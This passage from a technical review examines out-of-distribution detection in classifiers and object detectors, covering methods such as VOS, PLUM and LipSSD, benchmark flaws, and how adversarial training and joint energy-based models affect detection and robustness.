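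Khanna and colleagues also varied the number of layers on top of features from another pre-trained model, CLIP. As the number grew from one to four, detection on CIFAR-10 got worse with ordinary ReLU layers and improved slightly with radial basis layers. Training even a few ordinary layers to separate the known classes can therefore discard information that a detector needs. The good results of the Mahalanobis distance here and its poor results in Ray's first test are consistent with this. A simple distance works well with broad pre-trained features but may not work well with features trained only to separate ten classes.

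### Evidence for classes and for numbers

The case for distance scores rests almost entirely on classification.

| Method | Tests with classes | Tests with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Photographs, up to all ImageNet classes | None |
| SNGP | Photographs, chatbot requests, DNA sequences | One curve, output layer only |
| DAB | Photographs, up to all ImageNet classes | Two curves and one small table |
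| Radial basis function networks | Digits and photographs | None |

Of these methods, only DAB has a measured OOD detection result for regression. That result comes from one small table of building data, with inputs from unrelated tables as the OOD set. None of the methods' regression tests uses images, text or a gradual change in conditions. The Natural Posterior Network, by contrast, was tested on a change of season and a change from indoor to street scenes.

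Good results on classification may not carry over to regression. A classifier with ten classes has to separate ten groups of features, so its features must vary in several directions. A regression network with one output computes it as a weighted sum of the features, so its loss depends only on how the features vary in the direction set by the weights. If training lets the variation in other directions shrink, inputs that differ in every respect except the predicted number could end up with nearly the same features. SNGP's limits on the hidden layers address this risk, but the SNGP papers tested them only on classifiers. DAB instead relies on a few features that stay close to the codebook, and these features need not contain anything beyond what the prediction requires.

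## Tests on object detectors, which output a class and a box together

A regression network with one output may discard most of the information that distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. An object detector has a richer task because its features must support a class and a box for every object in the image. Most published tests still compute the out-of-distribution score from the class logits or the features, and very few use the predicted box.

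### How a detector produces its two outputs

Most of the tests below use Faster R-CNN. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image x into a map of features. A small proposal network then marks boxes that seem to contain an object. For each proposed box b, the detector pools the features inside it and computes a single vector h(x, b). One output layer turns this vector into logits for the known classes and for "background", and another turns it into corrections to the box's four coordinates.

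Training minimises the sum of a class loss and a box loss. A proposal that covers only background has no true box, so it contributes only to the class loss. Gradients from both losses update the backbone, so learning to place boxes also changes the features that the class layer uses.

Researchers measure how well two boxes match by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 33 pixels, their IoU is 67/133, or about 0.50. A detector often produces several boxes for one object, so it drops boxes with low confidence and, where boxes of the same class overlap strongly, keeps only the most confident one.

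### Missed, misnamed or badly boxed

A detector can fail on an unfamiliar object by drawing no box around it, giving it a known class, or drawing a box that fits it badly. The standard benchmark, which Du and colleagues introduced with VOS, mainly measures the second failure. The detector trains on BDD-100k or on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The OOD images come from two other large photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The benchmark counts every box the detector reports on an OOD image as an OOD input, whatever the box contains.

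AUROC and FPR95 don't count objects that the detector draws no box around. If a detector draws boxes around 40 of 100 unfamiliar objects and flags 36 of those boxes as out-of-distribution, its false positive rate is 10%, even though it missed 60 of the objects and accepted 4.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100k reported no objects in 59% of the benchmark's OpenImages photographs and 45% of its MS-COCO photographs. For the network trained on PASCAL VOC, the figures were 27% and 36%. The OOD images also contained known classes, such as people and dining tables, so the benchmark counted some correct detections as errors.

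Montoya and colleagues removed these overlaps by hand and compared the detectors' boxes with the labelled objects. When the OOD objects resembled the training classes, the methods found and flagged about 14% of them on average. For the least similar objects, methods that used logits found about 3% and methods that used features found about 9%. The detectors found near-OOD objects more easily but were more likely to assign them a known class, and they mostly drew no box around far-OOD objects. AUROC and FPR95 showed little of this difference.

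These percentages depend on the confidence threshold below which the detector drops a box. A lower threshold would keep more objects for OOD scoring, but also more false boxes. Missing labels also affect the percentages, because a correctly flagged object counts as a mistake if nobody labelled it.

### Virtual outlier synthesis

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), introduced by Du and colleagues in 2022, creates artificial outliers in the feature space, which is much easier than generating realistic images of unknown objects. During training, VOS stores the features of 1,000 recent objects per class and fits a Gaussian to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then draws 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.

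These outliers lie only slightly beyond the class. With 1,000 features, for example, a typical draw has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,000 from its class centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws has one of about 1,175. Taking square roots, the outlier is only about 8% farther from the centre than a typical draw. If the real features follow the bell curve, training on such points encourages a tight boundary around each class.

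The class layer computes logits for real objects and outliers alike, and VOS combines them into a weighted energy:

E(x, b) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k(x, b)).

The network learns the weights w_k, which help when some classes are much more common than others. A small extra network φ turns the energy into the probability that the object is in-distribution:

p_in = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E))).

The extra term in the training loss is −log p_in for a real object and −log(1 − p_in) for an outlier. If φ(E) = −2, p_in is 0.88, so the term is 0.13 for a real object and 2.13 for an outlier. The score does not use the box coordinates themselves.

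With MS-COCO as OOD data, VOS lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 56.9% to 47.5% for PASCAL VOC and from 60.1% to 44.3% for BDD-100k. Accuracy on known objects did not fall. On PASCAL VOC, mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the labelled objects without adding false ones, was 48.9% with VOS and 48.7% without it. Switching to another backbone reduced the FPR95 on BDD-100k further, to 36.6%.

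Du and colleagues also tried other sources of outliers on PASCAL VOC with MS-COCO.

| Outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary energy score) | 0.837 |
| Proposals with a high background probability | 0.773 |
| Random noise in the feature space | 0.860 |
| Virtual outliers | 0.887 |
| Real photographs from OpenImages | 0.902 |

Noise alone provided almost half of the gain over the ordinary energy score, so much of the benefit does not depend on placing outliers carefully at the edge of the classes. Real outliers did slightly better than artificial ones, but collecting them requires checking that they contain no known classes.

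### Later results and the layer that the score uses

By November 2026, a method that does not retrain the detector had outperformed VOS. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) introduced PLUM, which pools the backbone's last features inside the box, scales them to length 1 and computes a Mahalanobis distance on them. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC for Faster R-CNN from the paper's comparison. SAFE, a 2023 method, leaves the detector unchanged but trains a small network on its features.

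| Method | VOC / MS-COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD / MS-COCO | BDD / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57.4%, 0.836 | 59.7%, 0.826 | 60.0%, 0.775 | 56.0%, 0.792 |
| VOS | 46.4%, 0.896 | 54.4%, 0.857 | 45.9%, 0.865 | 37.0%, 0.887 |
| SAFE | 51.1%, 0.786 | 24.0%, 0.907 | 23.9%, 0.920 | 14.0%, 0.953 |
| PLUM | 44.2%, 0.915 | 29.3%, 0.945 | 24.4%, 0.951 | 13.9%, 0.975 |

PLUM gains much of its advantage by comparing each box only with familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image border. Lee and colleagues illustrate the reason with invented distances. Familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unfamiliar objects average 2 more at each size. A single threshold that accepts 95% of familiar boxes is about 11.3, so it also accepts nearly every unfamiliar object in a large box. Using a separate threshold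 for each size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

On PASCAL VOC, comparing boxes in this way raised the real AUROC of the same distance from 0.742 to 0.930, averaged over the two OOD sets. It also made the false alarm rate more even across groups. On BDD-100k, using one threshold for all boxes rejected between 0% and 36.6% of a group's familiar objects, while PLUM rejected between 2.6% and 5.8%.

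The choice of layer mattered too. With the same comparison between similar boxes, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the backbone's last features but only 0.650 on the vector just before the two output layers. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, showed the same pattern, with 0.929 on its backbone and 0.488 on its last internal layer. The late layers lost information used by this score even though the detectors learned to predict a box as well as a class.

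A high score may partly reflect differences between the photographs, since the familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different collections. Lee and colleagues tested this with boxes that contained no object, for which an AUROC of 0.5 is ideal. SAFE's AUROC on these boxes differed from 0.5 by up to 0.44. When its familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from MS-COCO, its AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. PLUM's AUROC hardly changed in that test. On empty boxes, however, it reached 0.735 for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages, so its AUROC of 0.945 on objects from those collections partly reflects the source of the images.

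The evidence on VOS conflicts. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from MS-COCO. In their own test with familiar objects from MS-COCO, VOS's AUROC changed by only 0.001.

Some newer methods use a second model. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) leaves the detector unchanged and prompts SAM3, a separate pre-trained image model, with object classes. Such a system may detect more unfamiliar objects, but it is no longer a single network.

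### Whether the box output adds information

In Faster R-CNN, the class layer and the box layer apply different weights to the same feature vector h(x, b). FEVER-OOD describes a blind spot in which the features change but every logit stays the same. Such a change could therefore still alter the box output. But the training loss does not make the box layer respond to unfamiliar objects in any particular way.

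Using the box output as a score requires a measure of its uncertainty, and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that detectors do not estimate the uncertainty of the box location by default. *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection* (2018) added a predicted variance for each coordinate, arguing that class confidence is not always strongly related to location confidence. The two outputs can therefore contain different information, but this result concerns the accuracy of boxes, not unfamiliar objects.

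An even earlier method, from *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), uses dropout to estimate the uncertainty of each object's class and box. It rejects unknown objects using only the class uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, and leaves the box uncertainty for future applications.

Harakeh and Waslander (2021) provide the most direct evidence in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*. They extended three detectors to predict a Gaussian distribution over the four box coordinates and trained them on MS-COCO. The distribution's entropy measures its spread. If the coordinates are independent and every standard deviation rises from 2 to 8 pixels, the entropy rises by 4 log 4, or about 5.5.

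Harakeh and Waslander found that the entropy of false detections was lowest on ordinary MS-COCO images, higher on OpenImages photographs of the same classes, and highest on OpenImages photographs without any known class. This order held for all three training losses they tried. The predicted box therefore contains some information about how unfamiliar an image is.

The result does not show how well box entropy would detect OOD objects. Harakeh and Waslander present histograms of the entropy but no AUROC or FPR95. They also compare false detections with one another, whereas an OOD detector has to separate unfamiliar objects from correct detections of familiar ones. They do not test whether the box entropy catches objects that a score based on the class logits misses.

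The same experiments reveal a weakness of the predicted variance. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, another common detector, were trained mostly on proposals whose IoU with the true box was between 0.5 and 0.9. Within that range, worse boxes had higher entropy, as they should. Below 0.5, the entropy fell as the boxes became worse, so an unfamiliar object with a very bad box could receive a low uncertainty. DETR was trained on the full range of IoU, and its entropy rose steadily with the error.

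The training loss also affects the variance. The usual loss made DETR and RetinaNet predict wide curves even for accurate boxes. Harakeh and Waslander replaced it with a loss called the "energy score", which is unrelated to the energy of the logits. For several boxes z_i drawn from the predicted curve and the true box z, it is

average of ‖z_i − z‖ − ½ × average of ‖z_i − z_j‖.

The first term rewards predicted boxes that are close to the true ones, and the second keeps the curve from becoming too narrow. In DETR, this change reduced the boxes' calibration error from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised mAP from 37.1% to 40.0%.

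*Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as combining the uncertainty of the class and the box, but its formula for the OOD score contains only the energy of the class logits. The method adds random variation to the weights of a trained detector, in the backbone, the class layers or the box layers. Added to VOS, it changed AUROC from 0.869 to 0.873 on BDD-100k and from 0.887 to 0.888 on PASCAL VOC, and both changes are smaller than the variation between runs. With the ordinary energy score, the gain on BDD-100k was clearer, from 0.775 to 0.821, but this does not show that box uncertainty was responsible.

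A newer system, OCSI-Net, does use geometry. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Proposals* that detectors often label some overlapping proposals for one object as known and others as unknown. OCSI-Net groups these proposals, combines their class evidence into a single decision, and uses a geometry-based uncertainty measure to stabilise training near the boundary between known and unknown. It improved a combined measure of known and unknown detection by an average of 6.83% over the next best method, but this gain is for the whole system and does not isolate the contribution of the geometry.

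Box regression has a clearer use in finding objects that a detector would otherwise miss. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) avoids training the proposal network to treat unknown objects as background. Its network instead predicts "centerness", a measure of how close a point is to the middle of its box. If l, r, t and b are the distances from the point to the left, right, top and bottom edges, the usual formula is

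centerness = √( min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b) ).

A point 20 pixels from the left edge of its box, 80 from the right and halfway between top and bottom has a centerness of 0.5. Centerness does not depend on the class, so the network can learn it from all known objects and apply it to new ones. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) combines centerness with a classifier that separates objects from background. A high value suggests that a region contains an object but does not indicate whether its class is familiar, so the system still needs an OOD score.

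Few studies have examined box uncertainty as an OOD signal, and there is only weak evidence that it improves on a good score based on classes or features. Box size and position helped much more clearly in PLUM, but only as a basis for comparison. They can mislead when used directly as evidence. In the test of Deformable DETR on BDD-100k, only 2.7% of familiar boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of unfamiliar ones. Border contact alone therefore gave an AUROC of about 0.65, even though touching the border doesn't make an object unfamiliar.

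### LipSSD, a detector with limited sensitivity

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the outputs of the detector SSD can change when its input changes. SSD predicts classes and boxes directly from several feature maps, without a separate proposal stage. LipSSD replaces SSD's convolutions with nearly orthogonal ones, and its activation layers and most of its pooling layers with versions that have Lipschitz constant 1. One original pooling layer remains and can increase distances by up to a factor of three, which multiplies the bound for every later layer.

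Lébé and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of the class layer but not that of the box layer, because they consider it an open question how well networks with a small Lipschitz constant can fit regression targets. The box layer still gains some protection from the limited backbone that supplies its features. One could calculate the box layer's own constant after training, since a convolutional output layer is linear, but nothing in the training keeps it small.

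Even limits on both outputs would not give a simple guarantee for the final list of objects. Suppose the detector treats boxes of the same class as duplicates when their IoU is above 0.5, and keeps only the most confident one. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels then count as duplicates if they are offset horizontally by 33 pixels, but as two objects if they are offset by 34. If two duplicates have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny perturbation can also reverse their order and change which box is kept. Evaluation has a sharp cutoff too, because a predicted box counts as correct only if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold.

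LipSSD provides no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks. The table gives mAP, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more. SLipSSD is a variant with a larger Lipschitz constant. KITTI contains street scenes and LARD contains simulated views of airport runways. The Euclidean attack size is 3 for PASCAL VOC and 1 for the other two datasets.

| Training data | Network | Unattacked | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Attack to erase objects |
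|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 24.4% |
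| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 47.7% |

The limits helped in every attack shown, including attacks on the box loss. They reduced accuracy only slightly on KITTI and LARD, but on PASCAL VOC, LipSSD's accuracy on unattacked images fell by 22 percentage points. The attacks are small. A perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over an image of 300 by 300 pixels, changes each colour value by about 1.5 of 255 levels. On the larger images of KITTI and LARD, a perturbation of size 1 spread the same way changes each value by about a seventh of a level.

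Lébé and colleagues also combined the limits on sensitivity with adversarial training. At an attack size of 5 on PASCAL VOC, the combined network did slightly worse than an adversarially trained SSD on the two attacks used in training but better on all four that were not. The largest gain was against an attack that changes the class labels, where mAP rose from 38.4% to 53.7%.

The LipSSD experiments measured performance only on classes the detector had learned, so the robustness result does not show whether it would recognise an object as unfamiliar. Answering that would require an OOD detection score for LipSSD's boxes and a count of unfamiliar objects that receive no box, both with and without attacks.

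## Comparisons of training methods on unattacked data

One way to find out how robustness affects OOD detection is to compare networks trained with and without protection against attacks, using unattacked OOD inputs. Adversarial training could plausibly improve or worsen detection. It discourages a network from relying on faint pixel patterns, so its features might depend more on the objects in a picture. But it also makes the network respond less to small changes, which could bring the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs closer together.

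### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet. Fifteen were trained adversarially, 22 were trained on altered images, and ten used recent recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. Seven used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar features. The other two were the original ResNet-50, which served as the baseline, and a network whose spatial filters kept random values. None was tuned for OOD detection.

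Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each network, including the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The eight OOD sets covered near-OOD photographs, far-OOD photographs and textures, the small greyscale images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. They tuned the detectors' settings separately for each network, which makes the comparison fairer because default settings usually suit ordinary networks.

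### Detection improves with accuracy, then gets worse

Several earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers also detect unfamiliar inputs better. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, and −0.082 for more accurate networks. It was 0.04 over all networks, so analysing them together would have obscured the correlation in the lower range.

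The value of −0.082 understates the decline. The paper reports a correlation of 0.04 as highly significant, which would be impossible with 56 observations, so the calculation seems to count all 9,408 combinations of network, detector and OOD set. The large differences between detectors and OOD sets then hide the differences between networks. When the results are averaged for each network, the baseline has an AUROC of 0.891. The ten accuracy-raising recipes all score below it, with an average of 0.817, and the most accurate network, TorchVision 2, reaches only 0.743.

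Krumpl and colleagues examined three of the accurate networks more closely. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques. The table gives FPR95 for two detectors, using iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as OOD data. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before computing the energy.

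| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The features of these networks varied less and had smaller values, and in TorchVision 2 far more of them were close to zero. ReAct depends on the high feature values that ordinary training produces, so it went from the better of the two detectors to the worse. Detectors based on distances or broader statistics of the features degraded less. None of these three networks used adversarial training, so poor detection is not limited to robust networks.

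### The effect of adversarial training by attack size

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists all 15 networks in the adversarial-training group. Each AUROC and FPR95 in the table is an average over the 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The attack sizes are those used in training, and the test images are unattacked. Euclidean sizes are measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, and maximum-norm sizes are given in levels out of 255.

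| Attack size in training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 0.891 | 42.1% |
| Euclidean, 0 (control) | 75.9% | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| Euclidean, 0.01 | 75.7% | 0.885 | 44.4% |
| Euclidean, 0.03 | 75.9% | 0.884 | 45.0% |
| Euclidean, 0.05 | 75.6% | 0.889 | 43.0% |
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 74.9% | 0.885 | 44.5% |
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 74.2% | 0.879 | 47.0% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.875 | 48.1% |
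| Euclidean, 1 | 70.5% | 0.860 | 51.6% |
| Euclidean, 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% |
| Euclidean, 5 | 56.2% | 0.745 | 71.3% |
| Maximum norm, 0.5 | 73.8% | 0.873 | 48.4% |
| Maximum norm, 1 | 72.1% | 0.859 | 53.0% |
| Maximum norm, 2 | 69.1% | 0.834 | 59.0% |
| Maximum norm, 4 | 63.9% | 0.803 | 65.5% |
| Maximum norm, 8 | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% |

The control network, trained with the same code but an attack size of zero, almost matches the baseline, so the code itself does not explain the decline. Up to a Euclidean size of 0.1, the differences are small and irregular, and the network trained at 0.05 detects better than the one trained at 0.03. At larger sizes detection gets steadily worse, and at a Euclidean size of 3 the average detector accepts about two thirds of OOD inputs. An attack of that size is still visually small, since spreading it evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image changes each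 colour value by about two levels out of 255.

Some of the mildly robust networks are better calibrated than the baseline, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. The network with a maximum-norm size of 0.5 has a calibration error of 1.2%, against 3.6% for the baseline. However, its FPR95 is higher (48.4% against 42.1%), so better calibration on familiar images did not bring better detection.

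Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training compresses the logit margins, the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Compression alone would not lower the AUROC of every score. If training halved all logits, for example, the AUROC of the largest logit would stay the same because the inputs would keep their order. For that AUROC to fall, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs must also overlap more.

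### Robustness and lost accuracy vary together

Training with larger attacks reduces accuracy as well as detection. The 15 networks in the table rank almost the same by accuracy as by AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.96. These networks alone therefore don't show whether detection got worse because the network became robust or because it became a poorer classifier. The study also did not measure accuracy under attack, so the attack size in training has to serve as a proxy for robustness.

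Some of the other networks in the study have similar accuracy without adversarial training, so they allow a rough check. StyleAugment changes the style of training images. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, with versions trained for 100 or 300 passes through the data. The last network in the table was trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
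|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, Euclidean 0.1 | 74.9% | 0.885 | 44.5% |
| StyleAugment | 74.7% | 0.884 | 43.9% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm 1 | 72.1% | 0.859 | 53.0% |
| MoCo v3, 300 passes | 72.8% | 0.853 | 50.6% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm 2 | 69.1% | 0.834 | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3, 100 passes | 69.0% | 0.841 | 50.3% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% |
| Repainted images | 60.2% | 0.847 | 47.2% |

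In the first two pairs, the adversarially trained network detects about as well as its counterpart. In the third, its FPR95 is nearly nine points higher, and in the fourth, it is much worse on both measures despite its higher accuracy. This suggests that lost accuracy can explain the effect of mild adversarial training but not all of the effect of strong adversarial training.

The evidence is weak because each pair differs in more than robustness. The last pair is the least reliable, because ordinary photographs already differ from the training data of a network that learned from repainted ones. Accuracy also predicts AUROC poorly across training methods. The network with random filters classified 74.9% of images correctly, as many as the first pair, but its AUROC was only 0.798.

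Lower accuracy can directly reduce AUROC, because some detectors tend to flag misclassified familiar images as OOD. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by separating the familiar images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. The KNN detector measures the distance to nearby training features, and the GRAM detector compares statistics of the features at several layers with those of the training data.

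| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified images against OOD | AUROC, misclassified images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two values, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect classifications. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.6% for the network trained at a maximum-norm size of 8. If both values stayed fixed, this drop would lower the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 0.216 × 0.230, or about 0.05, and that of KNN by 0.01. The AUROC of GRAM would not change.

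The actual fall, averaged over all detectors, was 0.18, so most of the loss must come from changes in the scores rather than from the larger number of misclassified images. Krumpl and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found that AUROC rose and then fell as accuracy increased, even among correctly classified images alone.

A better test would be to train several networks to the same accuracy but different levels of robustness, measure that robustness with attacks, and repeat each training run. It would also need other architectures. Krumpl and colleagues tried four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting out-of-distribution data. They report no results for adversarially trained transformers.

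### The pairing of network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each part of the set-up contributes to the differences in AUROC. This method splits the total variation among the factors and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Group of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
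| Detector alone | 7.1% |

The other combinations account for some of the remaining variance, and the rest is unexplained. The pairing accounts for more than the network and the detector do separately, so a detector that works best on one network may do poorly on another. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, where most detectors do badly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

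How much adversarial training harms out-of-distribution detection therefore depends on the detector. Below the baseline's accuracy, where most of the robust networks lie, AUROC depended steeply on accuracy for scores that use class probabilities, such as the maximum softmax probability. It depended much less on accuracy for KNN and for fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. A distance score is the safer first choice for a strongly robust classifier. KNN would also work for regression because it needs no logits, though all 56 networks in this study were classifiers.

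SCALE had the best mean rank across all networks, 5.15 out of 21. It enlarges the features by an amount that depends on how their total is spread among them. GRAM came second with 6.54 and was more consistent. SCALE and ReAct both performed at or near their best on the baseline network. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that such detectors are over-specialised to ordinary training, the setting in which researchers usually develop and test them.

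### A detector that uses small perturbations

Adversarial training might be especially harmful to a detector that relies on the network's sensitivity. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) extends SCALE with a measure of this sensitivity. It slightly changes the small share of pixel values that matter least to the predicted class, recomputes the features, and adds up how much the highest features have changed. In ordinary networks, these features change more for OOD inputs than for familiar ones.

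AdaSCALE enlarges the logits by a factor that depends on the movement. The factor is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the highest ones. Suppose the features are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. If they hardly moved, the divisor might include only the top one, giving 16/8 = 2. If they moved a lot, it might include the top three, giving 16/14, or about 1.14. Larger logits give a lower energy, so the input with stable features looks more in-distribution.

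An appendix to *AdaSCALE* tests whether this signal remains in ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.01 and 0.05. The highest features still moved more for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. This can happen even if robust features move less overall. For example, if the movement fell from 6 to 0.6 for OOD inputs and from 3 to 0.3 for familiar ones, it would still be twice as large for OOD inputs.

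The test is mild because training had probably changed the networks little. Krumpl and colleagues' networks trained with Euclidean attack sizes of 0.01 and 0.05 were nearly as accurate as the baseline and detected out-of-distribution inputs nearly as well. The signal might disappear at a size of 3, where detection was much worse. A ratio of averages also does not measure how often the detector is right, since the movement varies widely between individual inputs.

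### Whether learning a density makes a classifier robust

The relationship could also run the other way, with a network becoming more robust because it has learned which inputs are familiar. Joint energy-based models (JEMs), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2020, are classifiers that also learn the density of their inputs. They use the logits to define a joint density of inputs and labels:

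p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

As explained earlier, ordinary classification training gives no reason to believe this formula. A JEM is trained to make it true. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, describe the training, which maximises

log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is the usual classification objective. The second removes the freedom that makes the energy of an ordinary classifier arbitrary.

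To increase log p(x), training lowers the energy at real images and raises it at images drawn from the network's own density. The network draws these samples by starting from an initial image, such as random noise, and repeating the step

x_{t+1} = x_t − (c²/2) ∇E(x_t) + c ε_t,

where ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the input, c is a step size and ε_t is fresh random noise. For a single number with energy x²/2, a step from x = 2 with c = 0.1 moves 0.01 towards lower energy and adds noise of about 0.1. The procedure therefore needs many steps to produce good samples. Jiang and colleagues note that on complex images, the sampling can be inaccurate where data are sparse, and training can collapse.

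There are two reasons to expect some robustness from this. Jiang and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation almost always moves an image away from the real data into a region of low density, where a classifier is more likely to fail. A network that models the density might handle such inputs better. The sampling also resembles an attack, because both follow the network's gradient with respect to the input. Earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite found that adversarial training and energy-based training change the energy differently but use comparable strategies, since both teach the network by contrasting one set of inputs with another.

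To test the link, they measured how much a projected gradient descent attack changes the energy of a CIFAR-10 image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that limits how far the predicted probabilities change under attack. SADAJEM is a later, more stable version of JEM.

| Network | Average change in energy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 10.18 | 0.1% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.3% |
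| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.1% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.1% |

The original JEM was barely more robust than a standard classifier in this test. SADAJEM was far more robust, though less so than models trained with either form of adversarial training. Learning a density gave some protection without any attacks in training, but the amount depended heavily on the version of JEM.

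Jiang and colleagues conclude that a network becomes more robust as the energies of clean and attacked images get closer. The ordering in the table fits this conclusion, but the change in energy also depends on the scale of the logits. Their plots use the joint energy E(x, y), which is the negative of a single logit. If the table does too, dividing all the standard classifier's logits by ten would reduce the change from 10.18 to 1.02, about the same as for TRADES, without changing the predicted classes or making the network more robust. Adversarial training also shrinks the margins between logits, so part of the pattern may be due to scale alone.

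Elflein's results for energy-based density models suggest that learning a density in this way does not by itself make a good OOD detector either. One possible reason is the imperfect sampling. Training raises the energy only where the samples land, so an OOD input that the sampler never reaches may keep a low energy.

### Adding adversarial training to a joint model

Jiang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training in a method called EB-JDAT (Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training). It models clean images x, attacked images x̃ and labels y together, and its objective has three parts:

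log p(y|x̃, x) + log p(x̃|x) + log p(x).

The first trains the classifier to give attacked images the right label. The last is the density term of a JEM. The middle term is new. For each training image, the method searches for a nearby image with high energy, then changes the weights to shrink the difference in energy between the two. Suppose a clean image has energy −10 and the search finds a perturbed copy with energy −4. Training pulls the energy of the copy back towards −10. (The printed formulas for the gradients have inconsistent signs, so this description follows the stated objective.)

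The next table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack runs four different attacks, here with a maximum norm of 8/255, and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. JEM++ is another improved version of JEM. LAS-AWP is the conventional adversarial training method with the best AutoAttack result in the comparison, and WEAT is a method that interprets adversarial training in terms of energy.

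| Method | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 96.1% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | 41.1% |
| WEAT | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| LAS-AWP | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.4% | 64.6% |
| EB-JDAT with SADAJEM | 90.4% | 66.3% |

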